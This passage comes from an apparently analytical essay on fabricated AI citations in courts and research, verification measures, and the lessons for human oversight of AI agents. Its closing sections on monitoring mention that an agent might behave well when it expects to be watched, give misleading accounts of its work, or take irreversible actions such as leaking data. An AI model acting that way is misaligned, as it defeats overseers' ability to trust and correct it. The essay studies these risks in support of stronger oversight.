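Interrupting people is a stronger method. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes techniques from medicine and aviation, including checklists and a "diagnostic time-out", a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. In earlier research, people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they first had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but they tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. A lawyer frustrated by one tool can switch to another, so a pause is more likely to last if the court's filing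 system imposes it.

*PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool that shows researchers the evidence behind each claim in an AI answer, interprets the earlier experiments slightly differently. It reports that simple warnings had some effect when they stayed on the screen. Highlighting doubtful words or withholding the direct answer also made people rely less on the AI, but often slowed them down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad.

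Coming across fabricated citations may teach people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had done so said they verified more often. But they could also have found the fabrications because they were already checking more citations. A law school could test this by giving half its students a brief containing an invented case and later comparing how both halves check an AI draft.

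### The combination with the best support

The evidence best supports having the court or journal look up every citation before it accepts a document, and also making one named person responsible for having read the sources. None of the studies tested this combination, so the evidence for it is indirect.

An automatic lookup will almost certainly catch an invented case that has a searchable citation, and it takes the filer very little effort. It also works for people who do not know the risk or have no time to check, because it does not depend on them choosing to do so. The filer can correct the error before an opponent spends money on it. The main weakness is that free databases have gaps, so the system should request a copy of any case it cannot find, without accusing anyone.

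The evidence for naming one person to check the output is weaker. The student experiments support making someone answerable for accuracy, but the experiment with pilots does not. Naming one person at least keeps everyone in a group from expecting somebody else to check. That person should have to link each citation to the passage relied on, which would extend Ontario's rule on links to judgments.

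Training probably helps if it shows people actual errors, such as an invented quotation attributed to a real case. Lectures on the general risks of AI have much less support, and general warnings, bare promises to verify and additional signatures have the least. Courts still need sanctions for people who ignore the other measures, but moderate sanctions applied reliably look like a better choice than rare, enormous ones.

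### A trial that would test it

A court with electronic filing could test two arrangements by randomly assigning law firms and self-represented litigants to four groups. One group would file as usual. Another would have its citations automatically looked up before the court accepted the filing. A third would see two short examples of AI errors, then have to name the person who read the cases and link each citation to the relevant passage. The fourth would be subject to both arrangements. The court should assign whole firms rather than single filings, because a lawyer who learned to check citations for one brief would probably do so for the next.

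Independent auditors would then examine a random sample of filings from every group with equal care, whether or not anyone had complained. Existing case counts lack such a sample. The auditors would look up every citation and read two of the cited cases from each filing to check that they support the claims made. They should not know which group a filing came from. If they found a false citation, they would record it and promptly tell the court and both sides.

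The trial would not have to be very large. Suppose 4% of filings without the lookup contain a fabricated citation and the lookup cuts that to 2%. The court would need about 2,300 filings in all to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same few firms filed many of them. Auditors would need about 460 hours to read two citations from each filing, at six minutes per citation. Testing whether the two measures work better together than separately would take a considerably larger sample.

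The court should also record how much time filers spent, how often the software flagged a real case as possibly fake, and how many self-represented litigants gave up before filing. A rule could reduce false citations just by keeping those litigants out of court.

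## What this suggests for human oversight of more capable AI

Many plans for using AI safely depend on a person reviewing what it does. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a "human in the loop" as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Lawyers and researchers have already tried a simple version of this with citations, and their experience suggests an argument about harder tasks:

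1. Citations are among the easiest AI outputs to check.
2. Trained professionals who had a clear duty to check them, and faced personal penalties, often did not.
3. So naming a responsible person does not by itself produce oversight.

### How well the argument holds up

Checking that a cited source exists usually takes a minute or two and has a definite answer. Even when checking whether the source supports the claim, the reader knows which page to open, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written business plan has no such page to consult.

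Citations are not always easy to check. When Naboulsi used software to look up model-generated references, the results matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because of gaps in the databases it searched. But many of the sanctioned lawyers had not even checked whether the cases they cited existed.

The word "often" is harder to defend, because court records include the failures but not the errors that people caught before filing. Suppose people drafted a million filings with AI, half the drafts contained a false citation, and 99% of those were fixed. Courts would still receive 5,000 bad filings, more than twice the number of matters in Charlotin's database. If people drafted only 10,000 filings with AI, and half again contained a false citation, the same database would mean that nearly half the bad drafts got through, and nobody knows which case is closer to the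 truth.

Audits of scientific papers cover whole collections, so they can measure how common fabricated citations are, but few of the authors faced any penalty. The evidence therefore shows that many professionals who had a duty to check and risked punishment still failed to check, but not what share of them did.

That is enough to support the conclusion if oversight means reliably catching errors. It does not make the duty to verify useless, because more false citations might have reached the courts without it. A named reviewer who misses one bad draft in a hundred may be good enough for some work, but not where a single error could be catastrophic.

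People may also have skipped these checks because citations seemed clerical, and they might pay more attention to an AI system about to move money. Early evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, is not encouraging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop looking closely at them. Experienced programmers also tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says.

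### Errors that look right

A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up and finding that it doesn't exist. As models get better at finding real sources, a larger share of their remaining errors may be misreadings of those sources, which are harder to catch.

The AI checkers that Verma tested missed many wrong page numbers. They also caught only 74% to 93% of the citations that had been replaced with another case cited in the same court opinion. More advanced models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught 48.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions, while the older GPT-5 caught 55.5%. Newer models are now available, but a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is a better checker.

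Omissions can be even harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained hallucinations and 3.45% contained omissions. A summary can contain only true statements from a patient's record and still reverse the record's meaning by leaving something out. A doctor can find the omission only by redoing the work, just as a lawyer would have to do to find a decision missing from a brief.

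### Rare errors and vigilance

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This is called the prevalence effect, and it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

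*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. Mind wandering seems to be a large part of the reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from an experiment in which some of the 60 participants searched for targets that appeared 10% of the time and others for targets that appeared 50% of the time.

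How precisely people know what they are looking for also matters. In a small experiment in *How did I miss that?*, volunteers searched for some specific targets and for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, they missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. Someone checking for anything wrong with an AI system's work is searching for a very broad category.

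Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to reduce the effect. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to slow down, which is discouraging for proposals to require co-signers or pauses. The only method that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms.

An employer could do something similar by planting known errors in AI output. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback helped, but mainly when people were looking for the same kind of target as the planted ones. Reviewers who practise on invented cases may therefore get no better at noticing real cases that the AI has described wrongly. The breast-screening study found that planted test cases improved detection no more than having two people screen the images.

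Anyone who looks up every cited case will notice an invented one, however rare, whereas someone glancing at a picture can miss a rare item. The danger is that a lawyer who has looked up 200 good citations will decide not to check the next one.

Rarer errors are still good news overall. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but its reviewers then miss 40% of the errors instead of 10%. Out of 10,000 citations, 40 errors will get through, compared with 100 before. But if the better model also leads people to produce ten times as much text, 400 errors will get through.

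### More output than anyone can read

Liu and colleagues expect the work of verifying citations to keep growing even if models fabricate less often. The problem is worse with agents because, besides the finished product, a reviewer may need to see which tools an agent used, what messages it sent to other agents and why it changed its plan.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. About 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. A person can follow ten steps, but if an agent takes 2,000 steps in a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviewer needs almost 17 hours.

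Better accuracy does not necessarily solve this. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that compares only accuracy could easily choose the system that needs more of its employees' time.

Reviewers may also get worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents, although they call the evidence "emerging". A lawyer who no longer does legal research might find it harder to notice that an AI-written brief omits the most important case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend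 rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and making sure they still practise the underlying skill.

### The moral crumple zone

If a reviewer cannot realistically catch an error, holding them responsible for it mainly gives everyone someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but this one protects the technology and its designers.

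One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work properly and the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. American news coverage nevertheless focused on the pilots' mistakes.

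In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in safety features were switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later raised concerns that the driver had been looking at her phone or streaming a programme. Elish argues that the driver's possible negligence does not settle whether Uber had given her a job that people can do reliably.

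The blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and people sued the manufacturer.

Most of the lawyers whom courts have sanctioned do not fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Peter LoDuca, for example, could have looked up the cases before signing the brief in *Mata*. Michael Doell, the junior lawyer whom the judge spared in the Kansas patent case, had less control and is closer to that description, as are self-represented litigants without access to a full case database.

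Someone who oversees a fast-moving agent could easily end up responsible for it only on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons. It must be possible to trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is responsible only on paper does not meet that condition.

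The EU's AI Act tries to prevent oversight that exists in name only. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Organizations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to trained staff with enough authority. But the EU has postponed the obligations for one major group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, so little is known yet about how regulators will enforce them.

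### Green's critique

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

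*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen that illustrates the first flaw. Participants read files about defendants awaiting trial and made decisions about them, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in them. More recently, Green told the Financial Times that overseers face a simpler obstacle, since they "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

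Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. Under a similar rule for citations, a court that wanted to rely on a certificate would first have to show that the certificate made people check their citations.

One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. Green himself notes a study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Another reply is that governments have mostly tried poorly designed oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that such oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they propose a better, layered design in which one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many outputs and can have the system changed,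 and a third enforces the rules.

Law firms could organize citation checks this way, with the signer reading the cited cases and someone else recording every error found before filing and stopping the firm from using a tool that made too many. Gaube and colleagues would judge the arrangement by whether it reduced harm. Their position is close to Green's, since both would require evidence that the oversight works.

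Green's demand for evidence seems right for decisions such as whether to detain someone or cut off a benefit. But good evidence about reviewers is scarce, so applying the demand to every AI tool could stop agencies from using some tools that help people. An agency could start with a limited trial, in which it deliberately inserts errors and counts how many the reviewers catch before anyone acts on the results.

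### Work that comes with its own check

Some AI output needs much less human review because a simple program can check it. The best example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The author states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof. Lean's small central program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether it has 20 lines or 200,000.

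People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who reads a formula as ordinary subtraction may misunderstand which claim Lean has confirmed. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is provable because there are no such numbers. Similarly, if an AI system accidentally adds contradictory assumptions to a theorem, Lean will accept a correct proof of it, even though the result is useless.

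Checking a formal proof resembles the two citation checks. The kernel does the mechanical part, as a database does when it confirms that a case exists, and a person judges whether the result means what people will take it to mean. The person can skip the long proof and read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. Those definitions can be difficult too, but they are usually much shorter than the proof. Nobody may understand a proof even if it is correct, which is why STOC now asks authors to explain their work.

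The method works only if someone can state exactly what counts as success. That is possible for a theorem and for some properties of software, such as never reading outside its allotted memory. Passing tests is weaker evidence, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Nobody has a formal definition of a persuasive brief or a fair decision about welfare benefits. For such work, software can at most check the parts with definite answers and leave people more time for the rest.

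### Monitoring advanced models

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, written reasoning or both, and is meant to block harmful actions before they happen. This deals with the volume of AI output, since software can read every step.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. It adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. A company therefore cannot assume that a monitor that works on today's model will work equally well on the next one.

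### Where the comparison fails

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes three things that a monitor may need to detect: mistakes, unauthorized actions and the pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. A fabricated citation is a mistake. Even if training rewards models for looking well sourced, a lawyer can still expose an invented case by looking it up. An agent pursuing its own strategy might behave well when it expects to be watched, or give a misleading account of what it did, so reviewing a random sample of its work could make it look safer than it is. We can learn little about that danger from fabricated citations, because the experience with them concerns only whether people checked.

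People can also usually correct a false citation later. A judge can cancel an order, and a journal can retract a paper. This gives several people a second chance to fix the error, though it does not undo all the harm. Steven Feldman's client, for example, lost its case. But AI agents can delete files, leak private data or make payments, and some of those actions are irreversible, so a fine afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing them.

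A lawyer who files a false citation has an opponent who wants to win and may look it up. An AI agent working inside a company usually has no such opponent. The company could create one by paying a separate team to find faults in the agent's work and ensuring that the team's pay does not depend on releasing the product on time.

These differences suggest that overseeing advanced agents will be harder than checking citations, but another difference suggests it could be easier. Most of the lawyers and researchers were checking their own work, or a colleague's, while trying to finish it, so every hour of checking delayed them. A company can hire people whose only job is oversight, give them the power to stop the system, and slow it down when they fall behind.
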